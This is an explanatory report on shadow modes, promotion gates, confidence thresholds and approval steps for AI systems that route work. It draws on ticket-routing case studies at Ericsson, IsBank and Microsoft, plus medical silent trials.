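# Observe-only modes and promotion gates for AI systems that route work

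## What observe-only mode and a promotion gate are

Routing means deciding which team, agent, model or approval path receives a piece of work. Many organisations now use software for this, often built on a language model. The software may assign help desk tickets to teams, or send each request to one of several language models, usually so that a cheaper model handles the easy ones. It may also decide whether an action proposed by an AI agent, a program that plans steps and calls tools on its own, runs at once or waits for a person.

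In observe-only mode, an AI system that routes work makes and records decisions on real work, but none of them takes effect. Engineers also call this shadow mode or silent mode. An operator can run the system this way before giving it control. A promotion gate is the set of measured conditions the system must meet before its decisions take effect.

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that it charged her card twice for one order. The new router reads the message and picks the payments engineering team, with a confidence of 0.81 out of 1. In observe-only mode, the system only logs that choice, along with the time, the router's version and the ticket as it stood at that moment. A dispatcher who cannot see the log sends the ticket to billing, as the desk usually does. Billing refunds one charge, notices that the checkout code submitted the payment twice, and passes the ticket to payments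 engineering the next morning. Payments engineering fixes the code and closes the ticket. An analyst can now compare both choices with the outcome.

The router was probably right, but that depends on how the operator measures it. The router and the dispatcher chose different teams, so the ticket lowers the agreement rate, the share of decisions on which the system and the people doing the work made the same choice. If the right team is the one that closed the ticket, the router was right. A reviewer could also decide that the customer mainly wanted her money back, so billing was the right first stop, and mark the router wrong. The operator has to choose which of these measures the gate will use, preferably before looking at a few thousand such tickets.

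If the router meets the conditions, the operator promotes it, which means giving it more authority to act without approval. The operator can start with a limited release, or canary release, in which the router's decisions take effect on a small share of tickets, say one in twenty, and the dispatcher handles the rest. Demotion means taking back some or all of the router's authority.

### Logging, computing and enforcing

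Observe-only mode requires more than a log of tickets. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) separates the two. It describes a system that checks each action an AI agent proposes and returns allow, review or deny, and it recommends introducing the system in four steps. In the observe step, the system only logs actions in a standard form. In the shadow step, it computes a decision for each action without enforcing it, and reviewers inspect the mismatches with existing practice. In the selective enforcement step, it applies narrow allow and deny rules to well-understood classes of action and leaves ambiguous classes to people. Broad enforcement follows once the operator understands the changed decisions, the load on reviewers and the handling of incidents.

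Plain logging records what kinds of work arrive and how often, but it can't support a promotion gate because the log contains no router decisions to judge. Running the router over the stored tickets later would produce decisions, but such a test easily misses faults in the live connection, such as a field that is still empty when the ticket arrives. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for smaller companies, recommends running the agent alongside the existing process largely to find such faults: missing data, fragile integrations, false escalations, and unnoticed correction work by employees. The guide considers ticket routing ready to automate when standard cases are stable and risk is bounded, but recommends only a pilot for the broader job of service triage.

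Designs differ in how strictly they separate a decision from its effect. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may execute, defines shadow mode as evaluating and recording an authorisation without enforcing it. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, also limits what follows shadow mode. Its shadow mode records what the optional checker would have decided and cannot change any decision. Its canary path can then issue a short-lived, single-use permission, but only for a fixed list of low-risk read and comparison operations. This limits the release by kind of work rather than by share of traffic, which seems safer when a few kinds of work carry most of the danger.

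*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway for a company's language-model traffic that records usage at all times. Administrators turn on enforcement separately, either for the whole company or for a single pilot group. Before they do, users and administrators can see how a new limit would apply to real traffic without blocking anything. If a rule goes live without that stage, it counts usage from earlier in the current period, so it can block people as soon as someone enables it.

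### A small gate in production

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a promotion gate in a live system. The gate applied to a detector, not a router. The detector read the daily output of a set of language-model agents and looked for internal errors that the agents had turned into plausible prose. In shadow mode its findings appeared in a report, whereas in enforcing mode they would lower quality scores and page a human.

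Wu fixed three gate conditions before reading the shadow data, and all three had to hold:

- no systematic false alarm remained unfixed;
- the detector had either made at least one confirmed catch or stayed silent throughout;
- days without findings cost roughly no language-model calls.

The first shadow run produced a systematic false alarm, because a rule against repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared. Wu fixed it the same day. The detector then raised no alarms during the 26 days of the registered window, so it passed under the silence branch of the second condition.

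That pass mainly showed that the detector would not flood anyone with alerts. After promotion it ran for 12 observed days and again raised no alerts, so Wu reports its live precision as undefined rather than perfect. In offline tests it had caught all six known failures and none of four new kinds. Promoting it was still defensible, since the feared harm was noise and one setting would undo the change. A ticket router could not pass by staying silent, because it makes a choice on every ticket. Every day of observation therefore produces decisions that somebody can score.

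The switch to enforcement also nearly failed. Just before promotion, Wu found that the program launching the detector never loaded the file containing the mode setting, so the detector would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely even when set to "on". According to the reports on the first day of enforcement, findings affected the scores, but the scores had not in fact changed. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* guards against a related confusion by reporting the saved version of a policy separately from the version in force.

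### Shadow, trial and production in CHAP

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording work that people and AI agents share. The protocol is a public draft with two working implementations, and the paper still lists empirical evaluation as future work. It has three modes. In shadow mode, the system records an agent's output but does not deliver it. In trial mode, the system can deliver the output, but a person reviews every result. In production mode, local policy determines what gets reviewed, often through sampling, confidence cut-offs and exceptions for high-risk work.

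Trial mode limits risk by checking everything the router does, while a limited release lets the router act on only a small share of the work. An operator can combine them by letting a router handle one password ticket in twenty and having a person review each ticket it handles.

Shahid and colleagues recommend nine kinds of evidence for promotion from one mode to the next. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the help-desk router.

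| Recommended evidence | For a ticket router |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate with human decisions | Share of tickets on which router and dispatcher choose the same team |
| Override rate | Share of the router's choices that a reviewer changes |
| Abstention rate | Share of tickets on which the router declines to choose |
| Incident rate | Harmful misroutings, such as an outage report left in a slow queue |
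| Latency | Time from the ticket's arrival to the router's choice |
| Cost | Computing and model fees per ticket |
| Task coverage | Kinds of ticket on which the router has a record |
| Policy violations | Choices that break a standing rule, such as sending a legal complaint to an outside contractor |
| Stability | Whether the figures hold across shifts, teams and data conditions |

These measures do not all become available at the same time. Agreement, abstention, latency and cost can be measured in shadow mode. Measuring an override rate requires reviewers to look at the router's output, which trial mode guarantees but shadow mode does not. A router whose choices have no effect causes no incidents, so a clean incident record from shadow mode is not evidence that the router is safe.

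The protocol sets no thresholds for any of this. Shahid and colleagues argue that acceptable levels depend on the domain, and that a regulated insurer and a support desk can use the same signals with different policies. That is reasonable, because an hour's delay to a duplicate-charge ticket is an annoyance, while the same delay to a stolen-card report could be expensive. The draft's sample promotion logic leaves the minimum number of tasks and the maximum override and rejection rates blank for the operator to fill in. The only limits it fixes are zero critical incidents and zero policy violations. Every gate condition in the sample is a hard condition, meaning that failing it blocks promotion however good the other results are. The abstention rate has to fall within an expected band, which makes sense because a router that never declines a ticket is as suspicious as one that declines half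 of them. The last requirement is human sign-off.

The protocol specifies what to record but not how well a system must perform to be promoted. Setting that threshold is the harder part of building a gate. The protocol also lets an operator set a mode ceiling, the highest mode permitted for a workspace, and its checklist tells implementers to define demotion procedures before production use.

### A gate, a threshold and an approval step

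Confidence thresholds and approval steps are easy to mistake for promotion gates, because all three can end with a person handling the ticket. A promotion gate uses evidence from many past decisions to determine whether the system may act at all. A confidence threshold applies to each ticket, and the system hands the ticket to a person if its confidence is below the threshold. An approval step holds a single action until someone accepts it, regardless of the system's record or confidence.

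A sample policy by Shahid and colleagues checks the mode first. In shadow mode it only records, and in trial mode it sends everything to full review, so confidence has no effect until production. In production, work of high or critical importance still goes to full review. Other work gets full review if confidence is below 0.70, a spot check from 0.70 up to 0.85, and sampling or no review above that. The duplicate-charge ticket, at 0.81, would get a spot check in production, but in trial mode it would get a full review even at 0.99.

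A strict confidence threshold can't replace a promotion gate. The confidence figure comes from the model itself, and Shahid and colleagues state that the protocol makes no claim about what any particular value implies. If a router is often wrong at 0.95, a cut-off of 0.90 lets those errors through. Observe-only mode exists to collect the record of judged decisions needed to discover this.

Approval steps exist for a different reason, which is to make sure someone accountable has accepted an action before it happens. In one worked case from Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, an agent asks to deploy software to a live system and supplies an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the change. The governor still sends the request to a human queue, because the documents show only that the preparations are complete. On the help desk, moving a ticket between teams rarely needs this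 approval, but paying out a large refund might.

Such caution can also send acceptable actions to review. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tested their system on 150 constructed scenarios based on EU and Austrian rules. Two human annotators, working separately, would have allowed 80 of the actions. The system sent 30 of those 80 to review, and it allowed nothing that the annotators would have stopped. The researchers warn that reviewers with too many low-risk cases may start approving mechanically, and the approval step then protects very little.

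An approval step also has to come before the action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) separates checks that intercept an action before it runs from checks that read the logs afterwards, and only the first kind can prevent an action. An organisation that uses an outside company's agent may get logs but no way to intercept actions. It can still observe and raise alarms, but it can't promote its checker to a blocking role until it can intercept actions.

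### Capability and permission

Good performance alone does not justify letting a router act. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, rates every agent on two five-level scales. One describes what the agent technically can do, from recognising patterns to running an entire operation. The other describes what the organisation allows it to do, from tasks that a person starts by hand to authority delegated within a set policy.

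Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets an upper limit on its permissions. An agent that can reason but cannot plan or use tools may do no more than advise. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at a proposed level of permission is acceptable, and if it is not, they consider lower levels. If even the lowest level is too risky, the application needs a redesign. Similarly, an employee may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval.

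An agent's permissions depend largely on whether its actions can be reversed. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's commit to a source repository as reversible, but not a command to an industrial chemical process. Two equally skilled agents could therefore receive very different permissions, and a weaker agent in a tightly bounded job could receive more freedom than a stronger one elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the three lower levels, where people still perform or supervise the work.

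A promotion gate involves both decisions, which may be why people easily confuse them. It measures how well the system performs on this particular work. Choosing the thresholds, and signing off once the system meets them, requires a judgement about how much error the organisation will accept and who answers for it. Two help desks with identical results could reasonably decide differently.

### The outcome nobody sees

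Observe-only mode shows what the system would have chosen. It usually does not show what would have happened next.

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard notation. Let $X$ be the piece of work, $A$ the destination it actually received, and $Y(a)$ the outcome it would have had at destination $a$. The log contains only one of these outcomes, $Y(A)$. For the duplicate charge, the shop knows what happened when billing received the ticket first, but it does not know $Y(\text{payments engineering})$. The engineers might have fixed the fault a day earlier, or they might have left the customer waiting for her refund. *RouterWorld* (2026) applies the same restriction when testing routers that choose between language models. After each choice, the router receives feedback only on the model it selected.

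When the router and the dispatcher agree on where to send a ticket, the observed outcome applies to both. The outcome of the router's choice is unknown for tickets on which they disagree, and those are the tickets that promotion would send somewhere else. A high agreement rate means there are fewer such tickets, but it doesn't show how the router's choices for them would turn out.

Comparing the average results of different destinations does not fix this. Frauen and colleagues point out that a larger model can look worse in the logs merely because a company sends it harder questions. A help desk that gives its messiest tickets to its most experienced team will have the same problem.

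For a single question to a language model, you can run the other model on the same question and compare the answers, at some expense. Work with many steps is harder to check this way because each action changes what comes after it. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this effect by stopping coding agents partway through software-repair tasks, rebuilding their working environment, and letting a different model continue. After an early switch from the smaller model to the larger one, only about 3% of the remaining recorded steps matched what happened. When the same small model continued, 27% matched, so some of the drift came from the computing set-up rather than the switch. Predictions from the old logs were wrong in all five cases where success was at stake. Those five cases are weak evidence by themselves, because this was a small pilot with two modest models that solved almost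 none of the tasks, but the drift away from the logs appeared in all six pairs of runs.

A support ticket falls between these. Its text is the same whichever team receives it, but the questions staff ask, the customer's replies and any later transfers all depend on where it went first. Statistical methods can estimate some of the missing outcomes under certain assumptions. Observing them requires letting the router's choices take effect on real tickets, and a limited release reduces the number of customers exposed to the router's mistakes.

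## Ticket routing at Ericsson and Microsoft

Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telecommunications equipment, uses a tool called Trouble Report Routing to decide which part of the company should handle a reported fault in its 4G and 5G systems. For about a year, the tool only made suggestions, and it missed the accuracy target a manager had set. Ericsson then gave it a narrower task. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's progress from research prototype to daily use.

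Ericsson divides these systems into more than 20 modules, from applications at the top to radio hardware at the bottom. The largest module has over 1,000 engineers. Every morning, engineers from each module look through the new fault reports and take the ones they recognise. Senior engineers called coordinators then meet to assign the rest. Few people know the whole product family well enough to do this, so the coordinators had become a bottleneck.

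### A year of suggestions

The research began in 2011. By 2016, Jonsson and others had tested combinations of classifiers on about 50,000 reports from five projects at two companies. In March 2017, Ericsson asked a developer to turn the research into a product. He was told it would take two weeks, received a budget for two months, and showed a working prototype in May. The product applied logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to each report's words and to fields such as its severity and the site that submitted it. More elaborate models were only slightly more accurate and would have been harder to maintain.

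The developers then connected the tool to the fault-tracking system, where it attached a note to every new report while people still made every assignment. The note listed modules from most to least likely until their combined confidence reached 80%. For example, if the top three modules had confidences of 50%, 20% and 12%, the note listed all three.

This was close to observe-only mode, but coordinators and module teams could read the notes. People who see a suggestion may follow it, which makes a later comparison of their choices with the tool's less independent. Engineers also used the predictions to argue over who should handle a report. A manager in a low-level module told Borg and colleagues that other teams would insist a report was his because the tool had predicted his module.

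After about a year, the tool's accuracy was roughly 50%, compared with 75–78% for the manual process. In the summer of 2018, a line manager said the project would end unless accuracy reached 70% by November. More work on the model raised accuracy to about 65%, and Ericsson put the project on hold.

The tool did well on one module, although its average across modules did not show this. At a two-day workshop at the end of 2018, the developers and people from that module agreed on a less ambitious plan. The tool would assign only the reports for which its confidence was highest, because the evaluation data showed that accuracy rose with confidence. A project manager from the module became the tool's main advocate, and his module supported the developers. He told them he could manage two or three mistakes.

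The coordinators had supported the project from the beginning, but the developers still had to persuade senior developers, line managers and people in individual modules. These groups had their own objections, and nobody could speak for all of them. Turning on automatic assignment also required a decision by top management. One developer said all this was harder than building the software.

The tool made its first assignment without human intervention on 10 April 2019. It covered three modules at first, three more later that month, and all the 4G and 5G modules by the end of the year. One of its developers told Borg and colleagues that, at launch, the tool was as accurate as the manual process in the first module to use it.

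Ericsson limited the tool's authority to the cases it handled best after it failed the gate condition. The tool never met the original condition, and its accuracy over all reports was still below 70% when Borg and colleagues published their results.

### How the threshold trades coverage for accuracy

When a report arrives, the classifier gives each module a confidence score. If a module's score is above that module's threshold, the tool sends the report straight to the module's front desk, where engineers find the right team within the module. Otherwise, the tool only attaches its suggestions, and a coordinator decides where the report goes. A module's engineers can also ask to be emailed when its score is around 50%, so that they can look at the report early.

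To illustrate what the threshold does, suppose a router has made choices on 100 tickets in observe-only mode, and the operator has since found out which were right.

| Router's confidence | Tickets | Right choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 20 | 18 |
| 0.80 up to 0.95 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.50 up to 0.80 | 30 | 15 |
| Below 0.50 | 30 | 6 |

Without a threshold, the router assigns all 100 tickets and gets 54 right. The results at three possible thresholds are:

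| Threshold | Coverage (share of tickets the router assigns) | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 48 | 22 | 69% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 33 | 7 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 18 | 2 | 90% |

Raising the threshold makes the router more accurate but leaves more work for people. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.50 reduces average accuracy from 83% to 69%. These averages can mislead an operator because they include the tickets the router was already handling. The router gets only half of the 30 additional tickets right. If dispatchers get 70% of those tickets right, lowering the threshold makes routing worse.

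Ericsson's accuracy figures for automatic and manual assignment are not directly comparable. The tool's automatic assignments were right about 75% of the time, but they covered only reports on which it was confident, while the manual figure of 75–78% covers reports in general. The reports the tool was confident about are probably easier for people too, so coordinators might have done better than 75% on them.

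Module managers differed on how confident the tool should be before it sent them a report. Many wanted 98% or 99%, but the manager of one high-level module surprised the others by accepting about 50%. She reasoned that if her module was the most likely destination, the report would probably reach her anyway, because people tended to send unclear reports to the top of the system first. A wrong assignment would therefore make little difference to her compared with working without the tool.

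The developers lowered thresholds in the summer of 2020, just as Ericsson was rolling out many 5G systems. The number of automatic assignments roughly tripled.

The tool's confidence figures were probably much too high. Its first choice had a confidence above 95% on 29% of reports, about the same as the share it assigned automatically, yet only three quarters of its automatic assignments were right. The two groups are not identical, because thresholds differed between modules.

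### Results at Ericsson

Borg and colleagues interviewed nine people between October 2021 and January 2022, including three coordinators and people from high-level and low-level modules. They compared these accounts with records of 56 sprint meetings, the developers' regular planning sessions, and analysed tracking data from April 2019 to February 2022. Two of the interviewees had built the tool and became co-authors. Three of the five authors worked for Ericsson and so were partly evaluating their own employer's product, though the study includes plenty of criticism of it.

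On average, the tool assigned 30% of reports automatically, with 75% accuracy. Always choosing the busiest module would have been right 14% of the time. The results vary by module:

| Module | Share assigned automatically | Accuracy of automatic assignments |
|---|---|---|
| High-level module A | 25–30% | 75–100% |
| High-level module B, the early adopter | About 20% | About 80% |
| Low-level module | Below 20% | 65–85% |

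The study gives conflicting figures for accuracy over all predictions, including those the tool only attached as notes. Its monthly data show about 50%, while its summary gives 62.5%. If either figure is right, predictions below the threshold were correct between 39% and 57% of the time, so the threshold did hold back the less accurate predictions.

Reports that the tool assigned were also resolved about 21% faster than reports routed by people. The tool selects the clearer reports, which are probably quicker to fix, so Borg and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Bayesian causal analysis. They worked with Ericsson's experts to draw a diagram of what affects what, such as the quality of a report, its difficulty and its priority. An algorithm then worked out which variables the analysis had to hold constant. According to the diagram, adjusting for the model's uncertainty was enough.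 The researchers fitted this model:

$$\log T \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_1 + \beta_2 U + \beta_3 R,\ \sigma)$$

$T$ is the time from submitting a report to finishing the fix, excluding final testing and release. $U$ is the model's uncertainty about the report, and $R$ records whether the tool or a person routed it. The coefficient $\beta_3$ measures the effect of automatic routing at a given level of uncertainty. Bayesian estimation gives a range of probable values for $\beta_3$, and the 21% is the average effect.

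This adjustment is weaker than it looks. Within one module at one time, the tool routes nearly all reports above the threshold and people route nearly all those below it, so there are few tool-routed and person-routed reports of equal certainty to compare. The comparison therefore relies on thresholds having differed between modules and changed over the years. But repair times also differ between modules and years, and the model doesn't adjust for either. The 21% could easily be too high or too low.

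Ericsson could have settled this with a randomised trial that sent a random half of the reports above the threshold to the coordinators. Borg and colleagues say they could not turn the tool off for random teams.

A plausible reason for the time savings is that the tool works at night. One fault report arrived from North America between two and three in the morning, Central European time. The tool assigned it at four, and a team in Asia picked it up within an hour. The coordinators would not have met until later that morning, and the Asian team would probably have started the next day. For about half of the automatic assignments, the next coordinators' meeting was more than eight hours away. The tool saved time less often than that, because teams often pick up reports without waiting for the meeting.

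### Who gained and who lost

The coordinators had fewer reports to discuss and fewer arguments about where to send them. One said that the modules "don't hate us as much" now that the tool made some of the decisions. The high-level manager who accepted a 50% threshold estimated that her module saved up to 50 hours a week. Before the tool arrived, her module had received much of the work that nobody else claimed.

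Many of the problems affected engineers working on a large low-level module. They often needed the teams for higher modules to investigate first and narrow down the fault. When the tool sent them a report directly, they lacked this analysis and sometimes could not begin, even if the fault was theirs. If it was not, they could say so but could not easily tell who should have the report, so several front desks had to join the discussion. The module's maintenance leader wanted accuracy of at least 85% and said 80% was not good enough.

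A rough calculation supports him. Ericsson estimates that assigning a report by hand takes three senior engineers two minutes, or six minutes of work in total, so automating 1,000 assignments saves the coordinators about 100 hours. The high-level manager estimated that a wrongly routed report takes up five to ten hours. Ten to 20 additional mistakes per 1,000 reports would then cancel the saving, so the tool would waste time if it were more than one or two percentage points less accurate than people. This calculation leaves out the benefits of starting repairs sooner and shortening the modules' morning meetings, and it relies on one person's guess about the time lost to a mistake, but it shows why accuracy mattered so much more than the coordinators' time.

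Sometimes one person also lost time while another saved it. The early adopter's project manager told Borg and colleagues that tools are harder to introduce when one person spends 15 minutes to save someone else a day. A gate that checks only average accuracy would not measure who gains and loses time.

Automation had less visible drawbacks too. Coordinators no longer saw every report, so they had less of an overview of customers' complaints. Interviewees worried that people would gradually lose the skill of routing by hand, which Ericsson would need if it ever had to switch the tool off. People also can't watch for a tool's mistakes if they don't know it is making decisions. More than two years after the tool began assigning reports, one coordinator believed it still only made recommendations, and another wasn't sure.

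### Why a Turkish bank accepted lower accuracy

IsBank, a large Turkish bank, automated its ticket routing with much less difficulty. Its software subsidiary, Softtech, receives about 350 fault reports a day and has around 50 development teams. On 12 January 2018, a tool called IssueTAG took over assignment from the help desk. It had no confidence threshold, so it assigned every report. Aktas and Yilmaz chose its classifier, which had been 80% accurate in a test on one month of past reports (*Automated Issue Assignment*, 2021). By November 2021, IssueTAG had made 301,752 assignments, according to *Using Screenshot Attachments in Issue Reports for Triaging* (2023).

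IssueTAG was less accurate than the clerks it replaced. Its daily accuracy averaged 83.1%, compared with 86.4% for manual assignment. The real gap was probably larger, because the manual average includes about two and a half months of poor results after the bank moved some of its systems and gave the work to new teams. Once the clerks had learned the new arrangement, their accuracy reached 87.9%, nearly five percentage points higher than IssueTAG's.

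Even so, the average time to close a report fell from 3.26 days in the two months before deployment to 2.61 days in the two months after. Aktas and Yilmaz also estimate that the tool saves five person-months of clerical work a year.

The faster closing times can't be attributed to IssueTAG alone, because the bank changed its procedure on the same day. Teams had usually returned wrongly assigned reports to the help desk. Under the new procedure, they passed them directly to another team, and the clerks could no longer change an assignment. This worked well because the tool usually mistook one team for a related one, and related teams knew about each other's work. The bank might have saved much of this time by changing the procedure and still having clerks assign the reports.

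Nobody objected to the tool. The clerks, who were mostly non-technical, were glad to stop making decisions that caused arguments, and they kept the rest of their work, such as taking calls and solving simple problems. The support staff in the development teams wanted fewer reports to be passed from team to team. When Aktas and Yilmaz surveyed these staff, 14 of 30 took part, and 11 of the 14 said the tool was useful. The survey was small and voluntary, but it covered people who had to deal with the mistakes.

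Borg and colleagues mainly attribute the difference between the companies to Ericsson's size and the complexity of its products. They are probably right, but the two tools also performed very differently. IssueTAG was a few percentage points less accurate than people over all reports, while Ericsson's tool was about 25 points less accurate after its year of suggestions. Ericsson's line manager had been prepared to accept 70% accuracy, which was below the manual rate. The team for the low-level module objected because it lost hours to a wrong assignment, whereas the receiving team at the bank could often just forward the report to a neighbouring team.

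IssueTAG's assignments affected real work from the first day, so the bank needed a way to notice if they got worse. Aktas and Yilmaz added a program that looks for lasting changes in daily accuracy. In simulations, it detected a sudden five-point drop after 2.7 days on average. When accuracy fell by the same amount over 100 days, detection took 31 days. Detection would take longer in practice because nobody knows whether an assignment was right until a team closes the report. Operators deciding whether to demote a ticket router can expect the same delay.

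### DeepTriage at Microsoft

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has a harder routing problem. Any of thousands of teams may be responsible for an incident, such as an outage or an unresponsive virtual machine, and sending it to the wrong team leaves customers waiting. *DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that Azure has used since October 2017. The tool combines 16 models of several kinds and returns the five most likely teams.

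At first, engineers had to request these suggestions through a programming interface, while creating an incident, or by clicking a transfer button on the incident's page. The stated plan was to start this way and then "gradually move humans out of the loop".

Pham and colleagues built DeepTriage to include the right team somewhere in a list of five, which is much easier than getting a single choice right. An engineer can ignore four bad suggestions if the fifth is correct, but an automatic router has to pick one. The researchers describe DeepTriage's first choice as only modest and say that a fully automatic service would need a better one because no human would be there to correct it.

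Microsoft tried an intermediate step in which individual teams set up automatic workflows for incidents in their own queues. Each workflow first applied rules written by the team's engineers, for example that incidents with a certain error message always go to the storage team. If no rule fit, it transferred the incident to DeepTriage's first choice. The combined accuracy was above 90%. Much of that came from the rules, which were very precise but covered only some incidents, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate DeepTriage would be alone.

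The researchers trained the models on six months of incidents and tested them on another three days. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of suggestions that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the system finds).

| Type of incident | F1 |
|---|---|
| All incidents | 82.95% |
| High severity | 86.88% |
| Reported by customers | 76.38% |
| Transferred at least twice | 74.14% |
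| High severity, in core services | 91.15% |
| High severity, in core services, reported by customers | 71.49% |

These are F1 scores, not the share of incidents that DeepTriage would route correctly, and they are hard to interpret. If a list has five teams and only one is right, its precision is normally at most 20%, so its F1 can't exceed about 33%. Pham and colleagues must therefore have calculated precision differently or scored shorter lists. The differences between the rows are more informative. DeepTriage did worse on incidents written by customers and on those that had already moved between teams, which are the incidents where help would be most valuable. The three-day test was too short to show what happens when teams reorganise.

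By 2020 DeepTriage had about 1,000 users and received more than 1,500 requests a day. Junior engineers found it very helpful because they didn't yet know all the teams. Senior engineers used it just as often but praised it less. Many already knew where an incident should go and clicked the suggestion because it was faster than finding the team in the menus. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether the tool is ready to act alone, since a click can mean either that the tool helped or only that it saved some typing.

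### The team that closes the ticket

All of these tools learned from past tickets, and each needed a record of the right answer. At Ericsson, the right answer was the module that resolved the report. At IsBank, it was the team that closed the report, and at Microsoft, it was the first team to stop the damage from the incident.

This measure takes little extra effort to collect, because teams already record it during their normal work. It allows a router in observe-only mode to be scored on thousands of tickets without asking reviewers to judge each one, and it does not depend on whether the router agreed with the dispatcher. But it can be wrong in several ways.

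The team that finishes the work may not be the one that should start it. An Ericsson developer gave the example of a fault in a simulator that engineers use for testing. Someone has to check that the product itself is fine before the report goes to the simulator team. A tool trained to predict which team closed the report will send it straight to the simulator team, and that routing will count as correct even though it skipped the check. The low-level module had this problem with reports that lacked the higher modules' analysis. Predicting the final team more accurately could have made the problem worse.

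Borg and colleagues suggest two remedies. Ericsson could label past reports by the module where the investigation began, or the tool could first predict whether investigating a report will involve several modules and, if so, send it to the one where the work should start.

The team that closes an incident is not always the one responsible for it. Pham and colleagues found that some Microsoft teams, following internal policy, mitigated incidents that belonged to other teams. Microsoft then added a field where the team could name the responsible one. Even a perfect router would not eliminate transfers. Some internal teams have no direct contact with customers, so their incidents have to pass through another team even when everyone knows who will fix them.

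The final team can also depend on where the ticket went first. In the double-charge example, billing might refund the customer and close the ticket without noticing the fault in the checkout code. The record would then list billing as the final team, so the dispatcher would get credit for choosing it and a router that chose payments engineering would be marked wrong, even though the fault remained.

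Aktas and Yilmaz measured accuracy only on closed reports, because the correct assignment of an open report was still uncertain. But difficult tickets often stay open longest, so an operator who scores last week's tickets this way will mostly see easy ones and overestimate the router's accuracy.

Asking people to judge the assignments instead doesn't remove all of these problems. In a study of IssueTAG's explanations, Aktas and Yilmaz showed support staff 130 assignments and the words that had influenced each one. The staff rated 10 of the 13 wrong assignments as trustworthy, probably because the reports lacked the information that would have revealed the mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to score every assignment against the ticket's final team and have people examine a sample of the tickets that were transferred, reopened or closed by an unexpected team.

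### Language models since 2025

The three tools above predate the current generation of language models. Microsoft has since built a successor, the Triangle System, in which a language-model agent represents each team. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Triangle* that manual work and fixed rules are poorly suited to the task because incident data comes in many forms and knowledge about who handles what keeps changing.

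Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* describes the system running in January 2025. When an incident enters a team's queue, an agent compares it with past incidents and the team's troubleshooting guides, then accepts or rejects it. If the agent accepts the incident, it gives its reasons and an engineer reviews the incident. If it rejects the incident, it may send it back, transfer it to a team named in the guides, or leave it for an engineer.

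The engineer's review therefore protects only against wrong acceptances, which someone on the team will soon notice. An incident the agent wrongly rejects may leave the queue before anyone on the team has looked at it. A promotion gate for such an agent should measure wrong rejections separately and allow fewer of them than wrong acceptances.

Six teams were using these agents in January 2025, about half a year after the first deployment, and more than 15 others were preparing to join. Microsoft reports 90% accuracy, which can't be compared with DeepTriage's scores because choosing between yes and no is much easier than choosing among thousands of teams. The accuracy also depends on how many incidents were in the right queue to begin with. If 85% of them were, an agent that accepted everything would be 85% accurate. One team reduced its time to mitigate incidents by 38%, but the other five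 may have seen smaller gains. Microsoft was still developing the part that would find the right team across the whole company.

Another Microsoft system uses a language model to write readable triage rules. *Intelligent Triage*, a 2026 report, says the system ran on several Azure services for more than six months, with faster mitigation and accuracy about 10 percentage points higher. Readable rules could help with promotion, because a team can check a rule before it takes effect and remove it if it fails. In DeepTriage's workflows, engineers wrote such rules by hand.

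The word "deployed" in these reports calls for some caution because it can describe a system whose parts have been in production for different lengths of time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models in computer operations, discusses a Microsoft tool that diagnoses the causes of incidents. Its data-collection component had been in production longer than the language model that predicts the cause. Years of reliable data collection are not evidence that the predictions are reliable. Similarly, the record of an established ticketing system would not be evidence that a router added to it is reliable.

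AI services have also created more hard-to-route incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. Many of them had to move between teams, and they took about 70% longer to mitigate on average. Part of the reason is that almost half of these services were still in development or preview, with monitors that engineers had adapted from older products. DeepTriage had done relatively badly on incidents reported by customers, so a router that performed well on one year's incidents might do worse on the next year's.

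## A medical model that failed its silent trial

Ericsson's coordinators could see the tool's suggestions while making the decisions it was judged against. Medicine has a stricter form of observe-only mode, called a silent trial, in which a model runs on new patients as they arrive but the clinicians treating them cannot see its output. According to *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, the model is also frozen, so nobody changes it during the trial. Otherwise the results would combine the performance of different versions. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers also call a silent trial a silent evaluation or shadow trial.

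### Why clinicians must not see the output

Hiding the output, or blinding, protects patients from an untested model and keeps the model from influencing the evidence used to evaluate it. Researchers often judge a medical model by whether it predicted what the doctors did next. If a surgeon sees that the model predicts an operation, and operates partly for that reason, the prediction counts as correct even though it helped cause the operation.

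This effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and made many mistakes, so these percentages don't carry over to a real clinic. But a trial that used these radiologists' ratings as the right answers would probably have scored many of the wrong suggestions as correct.

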